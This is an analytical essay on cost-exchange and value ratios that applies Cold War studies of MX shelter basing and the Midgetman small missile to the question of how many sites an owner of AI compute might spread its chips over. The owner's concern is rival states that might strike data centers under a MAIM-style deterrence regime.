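# The cost of adding AI compute sites against the cost of striking them

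## What a cost-exchange ratio measures

A cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender pays to add one more target with what an attacker pays to hit it. American planners relied on such comparisons in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were trying to protect land-based nuclear missiles from a Soviet first strike. The United States could build more concrete shelters for its missiles, the Soviet Union could build more warheads to aim at them, and planners wanted to know which side could afford to keep going. The same comparison now applies to AI data centers, which house the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. An owner can put its chips in a few enormous sites or spread them over many small ones. Spreading them out forces an attacker with precise non-nuclear weapons to strike more places, but the owner pays for every extra site.

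### Why a state might strike a data center

The best-known argument that states would attack each other's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might gain a lasting hold over its rivals, so the rivals would not wait for that to happen. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the next step, that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked like an imminent threat to their survival. With the right stabilizing measures, it argues, this impulse could settle into a system of deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the system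 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's order of escalation starts with espionage and covert tampering, moves on to open cyberattacks, and ends with strikes on data centers, which they think "likely unnecessary". They still take the possibility of strikes seriously enough to advise building data centers in remote places, where an attack would harm fewer bystanders. Other writers, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the scheme would work at all.

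That advice covers where to put a site but not how many to build. One giant campus in a desert would satisfy it completely, yet a rival could still stop the project by striking that one place. Splitting the same chips among fifty sites would force the rival to strike many more places, but it would also cost the owner more.

### Aim points and the price to attack

An aim point is one place that an attacker must hit separately to destroy what is there. The term is used in missile planning. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, mention that the plan to hide missiles among thousands of shelters was formerly called "multiple aimpoint" basing. Aim points are counted by place, regardless of what each place holds. Evans and Schwalbe (2018), in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future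 Nuclear Forces*, explain that while missile-carrying trucks are in or near their garrisons, the attacker's cost depends on the number of garrisons, not the number of missiles. By the same reasoning, a hall with a thousand chips and a hall with twenty thousand are one aim point each if the same strike would wreck either.

The price to attack is the number of weapons an attacker must use to destroy a given force. A report by Evans and Schwalbe (2017) gives an example in which each attacking warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the missile silo it is aimed at, and the attacker will tolerate no more than 20 surviving silos. Against 100 silos, one warhead per silo leaves 30 standing on average. Each warhead in a second round destroys another 0.21 of a silo on average (a 30 percent chance that the silo is still there, times 70 percent), so the attacker needs about 48 more, or 148 in all.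 Against 800 silos, three warheads per silo leave about 22 standing, so the attacker needs about 85 more in a fourth round, or about 2,485 in all. The attacker therefore needs almost 17 times as many warheads when there are eight times as many silos.

The increase is this steep because the attacker wants to leave only 20 silos standing, which is a fifth of 100 but one in forty of 800. An attacker content to leave a fifth of any force standing would need about 1,180 warheads against the 800 silos, only eight times the original 148. Both goals are plausible for AI. An attacking state's costs would grow in proportion to the number of sites if it wanted to cut a rival's computing power by some share, and faster if it feared what even a small remainder could do.

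The example also shows that the cost of an attack depends on how confident the attacker wants to be of success. With a weapon that works 70 percent of the time, one shot gives 70 percent confidence, two give 91 percent and three give about 97 percent. Requiring 97 percent confidence instead of 70 percent triples the cost of attacking the same target, and any ratio that includes that cost changes by the same factor.

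### Two ratios that can disagree

The cost-exchange ratio divides the defender's marginal cost of adding one aim point by the attacker's marginal cost of covering it. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, not the average cost of all units so far. A ratio above 1 favors the attacker, who can cover each new aim point for less than the defender paid to add it, while a ratio below 1 means the defender can add aim points more cheaply than the attacker can cover them.

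The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Ronald Reagan asked to review the future of American land-based missiles, was considering this ratio when it warned that the United States might have to add shelters "not clearly at a lower cost than the Soviets’ cost of adding warheads". The commission could not tell whether the ratio was above or below 1. Two years later, the diplomat Paul Nitze set a similar test for missile defenses, that they be "cost effective at the margin", as Costlow (2022) recounts in *A Curious Criterion*.

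The value ratio divides the value a strike destroys by what the strike costs. It too favors the attacker when it is above 1.

War reporting has popularized a narrower cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an interceptor with the price of the missile or drone it shoots down. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from a NATO-affiliated center on air power, gives an estimate of 2:1 to 100:1 for Western ships against Houthi weapons in the Red Sea, with the defender's cost first. In CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, Wes Rumbaugh objects that such figures ignore what the interceptor protects. The favorite press example compares a $2 million missile with a $2,000 drone, but the missile was protecting a route that carried about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade, along with warships worth some $2 billion each. An opinion piece in The Washington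 Times (2026) makes the same objection about the air defense of American troops, which protects lives.

Rumbaugh is right that comparing prices alone is misleading. An attacker can make the same mistake by counting what a strike costs and ignoring what it destroys. Rumbaugh also accepts that the United States cannot afford to intercept every Houthi missile over the long term. So the price comparison still matters for how long a contest can last, even when each shot is clearly worth firing.

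The cost-exchange ratio can favor the defender while the value ratio favors the attacker, as an example with invented prices shows. A defender owns $900 million worth of chips, spread evenly over ten sites. Each site also needs $10 million of site overhead, the extra cost of putting the same chips in one more place: land, power connection, cooling, staff, security and network. The attacker can cover one site for $20 million, and for simplicity every strike succeeds. Spreading the same chips over an eleventh site costs the defender $10 million and covering it costs the attacker $20 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is 0.5, which favors the defender. Yet a strike on any one of the ten sites destroys $90 million of chips and $10 million of everything else, five times the $20 million it costs to cover that site, so the value ratio is 5.

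| Sites | Value at each site | Attacker's cost to cover all sites | Cost-exchange ratio | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $200 million | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | $55 million | $400 million | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 45 | $30 million | $900 million | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90 | $20 million | $1,800 million | 0.5 | 1 |

The defender can lower the value ratio by adding sites, because each new site leaves fewer chips at the others. The value ratio reaches 1 at 90 sites. Reaching that number adds $800 million to the defender's overhead, nearly as much as the chips are worth, and $1.6 billion to the attacker's cost of covering every site. A cost-exchange ratio of 0.5 means that the defender pays half as much to add a site as the attacker pays to cover it. It doesn't measure how many sites the defender must add, which is 80 in this case.

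The opposite case, a cost-exchange ratio above 1 with a value ratio below 1, is hard to produce. A strike that destroys a site normally destroys its overhead along with the chips, so the value ratio is at least as high as the cost-exchange ratio. It could be lower only if much of the overhead survived, as land does.

Marginal cost matters more than total cost in a building race because much of the total has already been spent. Suppose the attacker spent $400 million developing its weapon and then $20 million covering each of ten sites, an average of $60 million per site. Suppose also that an extra site costs the defender $30 million instead of $10 million. Covering an eleventh site costs the attacker another $20 million, so the ratio is 1.5, and the defender spends more than the attacker on every site it adds. If the defender compared its $30 million with the attacker's $60 million average,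 it would wrongly conclude that it could outbuild the attacker at half the cost.

Real programs have large fixed costs, so their total cost grows more slowly than their size. Evans and Schwalbe point out that research and yearly test flights cost nearly the same for a small missile force as for a large one. Soule and Davison put the cost of a shelter system at $31 billion for 500 surviving warheads and $41 billion for 2,000. Total cost is still the right figure for deciding whether to enter an arms race.

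Both ratios also assume that the attacker can buy another weapon whenever one is worth buying. In a short conflict, the attacker has only its munitions stock, meaning the suitable weapons on hand plus those its factories can finish in time. A defender with more sites than the attacker has weapons may keep some of them even when both ratios favor the attacker.

### Adding empty places and dividing a fixed stock

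The MX was a large American missile with ten warheads. Under the shelter plan, the Air Force would have secretly moved about 200 of them among some 4,500 shelters, leaving nearly all the shelters empty. An attacker who could not tell which were full would have to treat every shelter as a target. Soule and Davison explain that an attacker able to destroy only half the shelters would destroy roughly half the missiles. Evans and Schwalbe, who call the idea a shell game, reckon it could raise the cost of an attack in direct proportion to the number of structures. The protection depends on secrecy. An attacker who learned the locations would face 200 targets instead of 4,500, and they would be fairly soft, since the shelters in their version would be less hardened than ordinary silos.

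The small missile that the President's Commission on Strategic Forces recommended, later nicknamed Midgetman, would make each target less valuable without adding empty sites. It was to weigh about fifteen tons, against nearly a hundred for the MX, and carry one warhead. The owner would buy the same number of warheads but put each on its own missile. An attacking warhead could then destroy at most one warhead, so the value ratio, counted in warheads, could not exceed 1, whereas a warhead that hits an MX in its silo destroys ten. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* makes the same argument in terms of explosive power, that spreading it over more launchers makes each one less worth attacking. The commission wanted research on smaller submarines for the same reason, since large ones with around 200 warheads each would be a small number of very valuable targets. It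 also noted that a given number of warheads is cheaper to put on a few big missiles, partly because each missile needs its own expensive guidance system.

An attacker that can destroy half of all the sites will destroy, on average, about half of what the defender owns, whether the defender hides its goods in a few sites at random or divides them evenly among all of them. Hiding them requires empty shelters, which are cheap relative to missiles, but it works only if the attacker can't tell which shelters are occupied. Dividing them doesn't depend on secrecy, but the owner must duplicate whatever each piece needs to work alone.

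Most proposals for dispersing AI compute divide a fixed stock, as the ten-site example does, but the resemblance to Midgetman is imperfect. The one-for-one limit was meaningful because warheads on both sides of the Cold War were roughly comparable. An attacker striking compute sites would be trading munitions for chips, and no rule keeps the value ratio of that exchange near 1. At a small site, the ratio depends on the dollar value of the chips the owner leaves there. Chips that train one model also have to exchange data with one another, which warheads never did, so dividing them among sites may reduce performance as well as add overhead.

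The evidence on these ratios is mostly indirect. The budget studies of the MX shelters estimate costs in detail, but for a system the United States never built and against a Soviet force whose size the analysts had to assume. Studies of single-warhead missiles can show how much dividing a stock of warheads among more missiles adds to its cost. Models of conventional attack show how the number of weapons needed grows with the number and hardness of the targets, given kill probabilities that the modelers choose. The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers provide evidence of damage to real sites, but there were too few to establish what a typical strike achieves or costs. Engineering and price data help estimate site overhead and how well distant sites can train one model together. A worked calculation can combine these numbers and show which of them affects the result most, but it can be no better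 than the prices used. Strategists' arguments include few prices and instead address whether a government deciding on a strike would consider the ratio at all.

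## Budget studies of the MX shelters

In 1979 the Senate Budget Committee asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) what the MX shelters would cost over the long run. Soule and Davison, who wrote the response, estimated the system's cost against seven different Soviet missile forces. Each estimate required 1,000 U.S. warheads to survive a Soviet first strike, so the difference between any two estimates is roughly the cost of offsetting the extra Soviet warheads. Soule and Davison chose the Soviet forces themselves and took the costs from an Air Force computer model that searched for the cheapest mix of missiles and shelters.

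### How 1,000 warheads survive

The United States then kept 1,054 land-based missiles in silos: 1,000 Minutemen and 54 older Titans. By the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would probably be able to destroy more than 90 percent of them with about 2,000 warheads, a third of the warheads on its land-based missiles.

The base case assumes that the Soviet Union makes no special response to the shelters. It stays at 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the limit in the SALT II arms treaty that it signed with the United States in June 1979. Those missiles carry 5,928 warheads. The United States puts 310 MX missiles into 5,500 shelters and retires one Minuteman for each MX, which leaves 744 missiles in silos.

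The Soviet Union aims two warheads at each silo, which uses 1,488 and leaves 4,440 for the shelters. About 85 percent of those, or 3,774, work properly and arrive. Of these, 98 percent destroy their target shelters, so the attack destroys about 3,700 shelters and leaves 1,800, or 33 percent. If the attacker can't tell which shelters are full, about a third of the MX missiles should survive too, or about 100 missiles with ten warheads each. Luck could change the result, but Soule and Davison estimate only a 10 percent chance that fewer than 80 missiles survive.

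The price of the MX missiles and their shelters was $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars. That consisted of $9.9 billion to develop and buy the missiles, $19.4 billion to develop and build the shelter system, and $5.4 billion to operate both for twelve and a half years. The total leaves out the 3,100 nuclear warheads on the missiles, because their cost was classified.

In this attack the Soviet Union uses 4,440 warheads to destroy about 210 missiles carrying 2,100 warheads, so the value ratio, measured as warheads destroyed per warhead used, is a little under 0.5. If the same missiles were in ordinary silos with two warheads aimed at each, the ratio would be close to 5.

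### Why the first shelters save so little

Soule and Davison plot how many warheads survive as the system grows in the proportions of the base case, with one MX for every 17.7 shelters. The first 2,500 shelters, nearly half the system, save only about 150 warheads, while the other 3,000 save about 850. This is the threshold effect, in which added aim points save almost nothing until they outnumber the weapons that can reach them.

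The study's assumptions about reliability explain the shape of the curve. When the attacker can aim two warheads at every shelter, it destroys about 96 percent of them, so building 100 more leaves only about 4 more standing. When the attacker has enough warheads to hit every shelter once but not twice, hitting a new shelter means giving up a second shot at another, and building 100 more leaves about 29 more standing. Once shelters outnumber warheads, the attacker has no warheads left for new shelters, so building 100 more leaves 100 more standing.

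The cost per surviving warhead falls steeply as the number of survivors rises. The $31 billion system with 500 survivors costs about $62 million per surviving warhead. Saving another 500 adds $3.8 billion, or less than $8 million each. Going from 1,500 to 2,000 survivors adds $2.9 billion, or less than $6 million each.

For Congress, half a system was therefore worth far less than half the money. Soule and Davison call the shelters "indivisible" and warn that cutting the number could defeat the purpose of building any. The completion date also mattered much more than the date when the first missiles were ready. The Air Force planned to finish the first few hundred shelters in 1985 and the last in 1990 or 1991, so very few warheads would survive an attack before the late 1980s. The Pentagon, however, expected the danger to the silos to become substantial by the early 1980s.

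The threshold applies to how many missiles survive, but the cost of attacking starts to rise with the first shelter built. Soule and Davison point out that even a system with no surviving missiles might be worth having if destroying it used up most of the Soviet missile force, because those warheads could not then be used against bomber bases or cities.

Just past the threshold, underestimating the attacker's available weapons by about a quarter would halve the number of American warheads that survived. If the Soviet Union had about 1,000 warheads that American intelligence had missed, on perhaps 100 missiles stored outside silos, it could aim one warhead at every shelter, and the number of surviving American warheads would drop from 1,000 to about 500. With 6,500 extra warheads, enough for two per shelter, fewer than 150 would survive.

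Neither SALT I nor SALT II limited how many missiles each side could produce and store, and according to a 1979 newspaper report, the Soviet Union had 1,000 spares. It was far from clear that Soviet crews could launch them, since they would have needed launching equipment and risked discovery while preparing it. But the United States might still have wanted to guard against them. Doubling the shelters to 11,000 would preserve 1,000 American warheads even against 4,500 extra Soviet ones, at a cost of about $14 billion. Placing the new shelters 4,000 feet apart instead of 7,000 would cut the cost to about $10 billion, but with less confidence that a shelter could withstand an explosion at the next one.

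### What each added Soviet warhead costs the United States

The study's seven cases show how the cost to the United States changes with the Soviet force. The last column is each change in cost divided by the change in Soviet warheads.

| Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Cost (billions of 1980 dollars) | Change in cost per Soviet warhead added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 3,200 | 250 | 26.6 | $4.0 million |
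| 5,500 | 4,900 | 300 | 33.0 | $4.0 million |
| 5,928 (base case) | 5,500 | 310 | 34.7 | |
| 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | 41.2 | $2.9 million |
| 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | 44.6 | $3.1 million |
| 15,000, smaller | 13,800 | 420 | 47.8 | $1.4 million |
| 23,000, smaller | 21,000 | 520 | 62.5 | $1.6 million |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the figure of about $3 million for each added large warhead. For 100 of its 310 missiles to survive, the United States needs nearly a third of its shelters to survive, so it must have about three shelters for every two the attacker can destroy. One more Soviet warhead destroys 0.83 of a shelter on average, so the United States must build about 1.23 more to offset it. At $2.6 million each, these cost $3.2 million. The cost is slightly lower in the Air Force model because the United States adds some missiles along with the shelters.

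The Soviet Union could also add warheads without adding missiles. Its largest missile, the SS-18, carried ten, but by one estimate it could have carried 25 smaller ones. Smaller explosions would let the Air Force build the new shelters closer together, which lowers the cost of each shelter from $2.6 million to $1.8 million. The American cost per added warhead therefore falls by about half, although the total cost is higher because there are more warheads. The cost per added warhead also rises gradually as the Soviet force grows. Going from 15,000 small warheads to 23,000 adds $14.7 billion, or $1.8 million per added warhead.

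These prices depend on being able to buy more missiles. Soule and Davison also priced a system that would hide the 550 existing Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each. Saving 1,000 of the 1,650 warheads would cost $30.9 billion, less than the MX system. Saving 1,500 would cost $109 billion, because 91 percent of the missiles would have to survive, which takes roughly 45,000 shelters on the study's assumptions. An owner who hides a fixed stock of missiles or computer chips pays far more to protect nine-tenths of it than six-tenths.

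### The Soviet side of the ratio

A cost-exchange ratio also requires the attacker's cost, for which there is much less evidence. Soule and Davison base the cost of large warheads on new missiles on figures that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave Congress in 1974. He put the cost of 1,000 Soviet SS-19 missiles, with six warheads each, at about $30 billion, or $47 billion in 1980 dollars, which is nearly $8 million per warhead. His range for slightly more than 300 SS-18s implies a cost of $6 million to $8 million per warhead.

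If the United States spends about $3 million to offset a warhead that costs the Soviet Union $6 million to $8 million, the cost-exchange ratio is between 0.4 and 0.5, which favors the defender. The American cost includes years of operating costs but leaves out the nuclear warheads on the added MX missiles. The Soviet cost is an American estimate and covers the warhead, its reentry vehicle and a share of a new missile. Even so, the American cost would have to double, or the Soviet cost halve, before the ratio reached 1.

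The comparison is harder when the Soviet Union adds warheads to existing missiles, because Soule and Davison give no figure for the Soviet cost. They say this would be cheaper than building new missiles, and they report that the Air Force believed it would still cost more than the American response. That response would cost $1.4 million to $1.8 million per warhead. If a small warhead cost the Soviet Union $4 million, the ratio of American to Soviet cost would be at most 0.45. At $1 million, it would be 1.4 to 1.8, which favors the attacker.

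Soviet engineers would have had to design and produce a new small warhead, test the missile extensively and solve accuracy problems, since accuracy tends to decline as a missile releases successive warheads. Much of that work would have been a one-time expense, so the marginal cost could have been low even if the whole program was expensive.

The Pentagon relied on the comparison despite the missing price. In a report to Congress, it concluded that the United States could match any Soviet buildup, partly on the premise that a shelter would cost no more than a Soviet warhead. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists that premise but gives no Soviet price to support it. GAO did not check the American prices either, because the Pentagon did not share the supporting data.

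The Pentagon claimed an exchange ratio of between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union. By 1981 the plan was for 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters, or 23 shelters for each ten-warhead missile. Counting warheads alone, an attacker would use between two and three for each one it destroyed, so the Pentagon must have been measuring something else or assuming conditions more favorable to the United States.

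GAO also had practical doubts, because the Pentagon had not examined whether it could get the land for up to 4,600 more shelters, raise the building rate from 1,150 a year to 2,000, or find enough nuclear material for the extra missiles. The building rate matters even when the cost-exchange ratio favors the defender. The Soviet Union was deploying about 125 new multiple-warhead missiles a year. If each carried ten warheads, it would add 1,250 warheads a year, and in the CBO cases, the United States needs about one new shelter per large warhead. At 1,150 shelters a year, the United States would slowly have fallen behind.

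Soule and Davison doubt that relative cost would have decided whether the Soviet Union expanded its missile force. The Soviet Union had probably spent more on air defenses over the years than the United States had spent to keep its bombers able to get through them, and it had kept spending. Its missile design bureaus and factories already existed, so continuing at the current rate might not have seemed expensive. But a large buildup might have provoked an American one, as had happened around 1960, and Soviet leaders might have preferred to spend the money protecting their own missiles. The CBO's model could not predict what they would choose, because the analysts entered the size of the Soviet force as an input.

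### Defending the missiles instead

A defense against incoming warheads can be cheaper than more shelters because it has to protect only the full ones. In Soule and Davison's example, 20 Soviet warheads that never fail attack 40 shelters hiding two missiles, and on average one missile survives. If the Soviet Union adds 20 warheads, the United States can still save one missile on average by building 40 more shelters. It can also do so by buying two interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a warhead, and using them only on the two warheads heading for the full shelters. This works as long as the attacker can't tell which shelters are full.

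The Army was developing a missile defense system called LoAD, for low-altitude defense. Each MX missile needed one LoAD unit, consisting of a radar, a data processor and interceptors with nuclear warheads. According to GAO's *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile*, a November 1980 report, LoAD would remain cheaper than adding missiles and shelters against a large increase in Soviet warheads, unless its cost rose by 167 percent while the cost of the MX stayed the same. That implies that the extra missiles and shelters would have cost about 2.7 times as much as LoAD.

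GAO said this held only if the Army's and Air Force's cost estimates were sound and LoAD worked. It had doubts about LoAD. The Army was designing the system for a milder threat than some intelligence assessments projected, because it assumed the Soviet Union would not develop a specific countermeasure. The Pentagon replied that any countermeasure would take long enough to develop that the Army could adjust. GAO called that belief unfounded for the time being, because the Army had not worked out how it would adjust. It also pointed to Safeguard, an earlier missile defense that cost more than $7 billion and was shut down because it was expensive and might not have worked against a growing threat. If LoAD failed in the same way, the United States might have to double the MX deployment quickly.

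A defense of this kind also faced a legal obstacle, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited it and the United States would have had to change the treaty or leave it. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), warns in its chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* that if the United States left, the Soviet Union might build defenses of its own, and the United States might then need many more strategic weapons to get through them. A comparison of LoAD with shelters leaves out the cost of those weapons, which could have been large enough to reverse the result.

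### Treaty limits and the incentive to build

Across the CBO's seven cases, the cost of ensuring that 1,000 warheads survive ranges from $27 billion to $63 billion, depending on the number and size of Soviet warheads. This is why Soule and Davison give so much attention to treaties. The lowest cost assumes a limit of 550 Soviet multiple-warhead missiles, as the Carter administration had proposed in 1977, and a ban on putting more warheads on each. Such a treaty would have saved the United States about $8 billion.

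SALT II would have capped the missiles at 820 and the warheads at ten per missile, but it was due to expire at the end of 1985, about five years before the shelters would have been finished. Its limit on testing was especially important because once the Soviet Union had tested a missile with more than ten warheads, the United States might never have been able to confirm that the Soviets had not deployed any.

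The Senate never ratified SALT II, and by 1981 the Air Force was estimating the cost of doing without it. Officials gave Congress four options for meeting a moderate Soviet buildup, which GAO reports would have added $13 billion to $31 billion in 1980 dollars. The CBO's three cases that exceed the treaty limits add $10 billion to $28 billion. Both sets of figures rest on Air Force prices, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

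According to GAO, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command projected that the planned 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters might be too few even if the Soviet Union kept to the treaty's limits. The CBO reached a similar view in a later report on defense spending, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *High price tag could scuttle current MX basing plan*. The CBO estimated that saving 1,000 warheads would now take 275 missiles and 5,828 shelters and could cost $106 billion, compared with the Air Force's estimate of $33 billion. Inflation can account for much of a gap like that. In GAO's report, the Air Force's estimate rises from $34 billion in 1978 dollars to about $70 billion with expected inflation included.

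*Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* describes a problem with shelters that budget tables leave out. Shelters gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build more warheads, since every added warhead reduced the number of missiles that would survive an attack. Most other ways of basing the MX, such as putting it on small submarines, gave it little reason to do so. Because the cost of shelters to the United States depended so heavily on a limit on warheads, the Soviet Union could also demand concessions elsewhere in exchange for accepting one.

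A race between shelters and warheads would also have been hard to end. The United States could not have stopped building shelters until they outnumbered the Soviet warheads that threatened them, and the Soviet Union would have been reluctant to stop adding warheads until it saw the United States stop building. A cost-exchange ratio below 1 would not have given either side a reason to stop.

On October 2, 1981, President Reagan rejected the shelters and recommended putting the first MX missiles in strengthened silos while the Pentagon studied other ways to protect them. The United States never found out how the Soviet Union would have responded to 4,600 shelters, or how much the Soviets would have spent on a response.

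## Studies of single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles

Reagan decided to base the first MX missiles in silos, which would put ten warheads at each of a few sites that Soviet planners already knew. For most of the next decade, the Air Force also worked on Midgetman, a small missile that would carry only one warhead, so an attacker would waste weapons by aiming at it.

### Trading warheads for warheads

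A MIRVed missile carries several warheads that can each go to a different target. An attacker would normally aim two warheads at the missile's silo. Medalia (1981), in *The MX Basing Debate*, explains that the second warhead makes up for imperfect reliability, and that the two should come from different missiles so that one failed launch doesn't leave the silo untouched.

If every pair of attacking warheads destroys its target, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy the ten on an MX, so the value ratio, counted in warheads, is 5. Against a single-warhead missile, it uses two to destroy one, so the ratio is 0.5.

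The pattern is the same with less reliable weapons. If each attacking warhead works 70 percent of the time, the first one aimed at an MX destroys seven warheads on average, the second destroys another 2.1, and a third would destroy only 0.63, less than the one warhead used. Against a single-warhead missile, even the first shot destroys only 0.7 of a warhead on average, so the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys.

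The number of warheads on each missile also affects whether a country gains by firing first. If two countries each have 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles, one can fire 20 missiles, two warheads to a silo, and destroy all 100 of its rival's with 800 warheads left. If each country instead puts its 1,000 warheads on 1,000 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them, two to a silo, destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its rival still has 500. The Congressional Budget Office's *Forgoing SALT* (1986) treats warheads on fixed land-based missiles as a separate category because their vulnerability "could prompt their early use in a crisis".

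### The Scowcroft Commission's case

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces, usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, the retired general Brent Scowcroft, began its argument for a small missile with the growing accuracy of Soviet warheads. Because of that accuracy, silos might not protect missiles beyond the end of the century, and stronger silos would only delay the problem. The commission added that non-nuclear weapons might eventually be able to destroy some fixed targets that only nuclear weapons could threaten in 1983. A country that can't protect a fixed target can still limit its losses by putting less there.

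The commission blamed arms control treaties for part of the problem. Silos are easier to count by satellite than warheads, so the treaties limited launchers, and each side responded by putting as many warheads as it could on each missile. By 1983 the Soviet Union had over 5,000 warheads on its land-based missiles, nearly five for every American silo. A treaty that made both sides cut launchers would raise that ratio further. The commission wanted treaties to limit warheads instead, so that a country could spread its allowance over more missiles.

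According to the study, spreading warheads out would raise operating costs, but the increase was worth paying. The study expressed hope that the total cost might even fall if both sides then agreed to own fewer warheads. It gave no final cost for the small missile, because that depended on how many the United States built and where it put them. The first five years of design and research would cost $5.3 billion in 1982 dollars.

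The same report recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos at once, at a five-year cost of $14.6 billion. This made the exchange worse in the short run, because 200 attacking warheads could destroy 1,000 warheads on the MX missiles, compared with 300 on the three-warhead missiles they would replace. The commission still favored the MX because the United States had already spent over $5 billion on it, and the commission feared that cancelling it would look like weakness and leave Soviet negotiators with nothing to bargain for. It also thought a surprise attack was unlikely to catch both the silos and the bomber bases, because the missiles aimed at each would arrive at different times.

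Reagan endorsed the whole package in a statement on April 19, 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983). A letter to Scowcroft that September suggested writing the preference for small missiles into a treaty (Reagan Library, 1983). Both sides would reduce their warheads every year, and a country might have to destroy three old warheads for each new one it put on a MIRVed land-based missile. Under that ratio, the United States would have had to destroy 30 existing warheads for each new 10-warhead MX.

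### Five hundred small missiles on the move

By 1986 the plan had changed, and the Air Force would put the small missiles, 500 of them in the Congressional Budget Office's version, on armored vehicles at four bases in the southwestern United States. The vehicles would move around at random, and on warning of an attack they would spread out over a much larger area. Soviet planners would not know where any one missile was, so they would have to cover the whole area with explosions, which planners call a barrage. The size of the attack they needed would therefore depend on the area the vehicles could reach rather than on the number of missiles.

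The CBO considered what would happen if the Soviet Union ignored the old treaty limits and built up to about 21,100 warheads by 1996. That was the top of the range the CIA had given Congress, and the CBO used it as an upper bound, not a forecast. In this case, the Soviet Union would send about 8,500 warheads, 40 percent of its total, against the small missiles. They would cover about 19,000 square miles and destroy 435 of the 500 missiles, or 87 percent. The Soviet Union would use almost 20 warheads for each missile destroyed, and the United States would lose about 3 percent of its total.

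These figures imply that the missiles could spread over roughly 22,000 square miles in the half hour before the attack arrived. The threshold effect also appears here, because no missiles would have survived if they could have reached only 19,000 square miles. Dividing the missiles between two regions doubles the area, so the same barrage covers half as large a share of it and destroys only 218 missiles. The number of warheads used per missile destroyed then rises to 39.

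All of this assumes that the Soviet Union could not find a moving missile and redirect a warhead to it in flight. The CBO thought that would be extremely difficult and costly. It also did not account for mountains and other impassable ground, which an attacker could have skipped.

The CBO estimated the cost of three ways to have 250 warheads survive an attack by the larger Soviet force. These are life-cycle costs in 1987 dollars, covering both buying and operating the missiles, and they come on top of about $45 billion for the original 500 missiles. The last column is a rough estimate of what the United States would pay to offset each added Soviet warhead. With treaty limits, the CBO assumed the Soviet Union would use 36 percent of its warheads, or about 5,500. The larger attack uses about 3,000 more, so we divided each cost by 3,000.

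| What the United States adds | Added life-cycle cost | Cost per added Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,436 more single-warhead missiles | $73 billion | $24 million |
| 593 two-warhead missiles, and a second warhead on half of the original 500 | $30 billion | $10 million |
| A second region to disperse in | $2 billion | $0.7 million |

Both missile purchases bring the total to 1,936 warheads, the number needed for 250 to survive if only 13 percent do. Each extra missile costs about $51 million under either plan, and the two-warhead plan is cheaper because it needs 843 fewer missiles. The CBO left out the price of the warheads, which it expected to be modest. Putting two warheads on each missile doesn't reduce the share that survives, because a barrage destroys whatever is in the area it covers. The second region costs little because the Air Force already had missile bases in the northern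 states and could spread the missiles out around them.

The CBO did not estimate what the extra warheads would cost the Soviet Union. Schlesinger's figures from the 1970s, adjusted for inflation, put each warhead at roughly $8 million to $11 million in 1987 dollars. At that price, the cost-exchange ratio is between 2 and 3 if the United States buys more single-warhead missiles, close to 1 if it buys two-warhead missiles, and below 0.1 if it adds a second region. The ratio therefore varies thirtyfold depending on how the United States adds to the same force, and a single ratio for "the small missile" would have hidden that difference.

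### Cheaper warheads on bigger missiles

The strongest argument for MIRVed missiles is their low cost per warhead. By 1987 the Reagan administration wanted both the 500 small missiles and another 50 train-based MX missiles. Each system would carry 500 warheads, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1987) could compare them directly.

Developing, buying and building the train system would cost $8.4 billion in 1988 dollars, compared with $37.4 billion for the small missiles. Operating costs would be about $230 million a year for the trains and $580 million for the small missiles. Over 15 years, the life-cycle cost would be about $12 billion for the trains and $46 billion for the small missiles.

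If both systems had time to disperse, about 405 warheads would survive on each, at a life-cycle cost of $29.6 million per surviving warhead for the trains and $113.6 million for the small missiles. But the trains needed about six hours to disperse, and the small missiles about half an hour. For a surprise attack, the CBO assumed that 5 percent of the train-based warheads and 60 percent of those on small missiles would survive, which raises the cost per surviving warhead to about $600 million for the trains and $189 million for the small missiles.

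With the CBO's numbers, the small missile is cheaper per expected survivor only if the chance of a surprise attack before the trains disperse is above about 87 percent. This calculation favors the trains too much, because the attacker chooses when to strike and would prefer to do so while the trains are still at their bases. A government that needs a minimum number of survivors in the worst case would also care little about the average.

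The CBO's life-cycle costs exclude money that Congress had already appropriated, which is the right way to decide what to buy next. But the MX was much further along than the small missile, and much of the small missile's cost was for development that the MX had already been through. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what it generally costs to divide warheads among more missiles.

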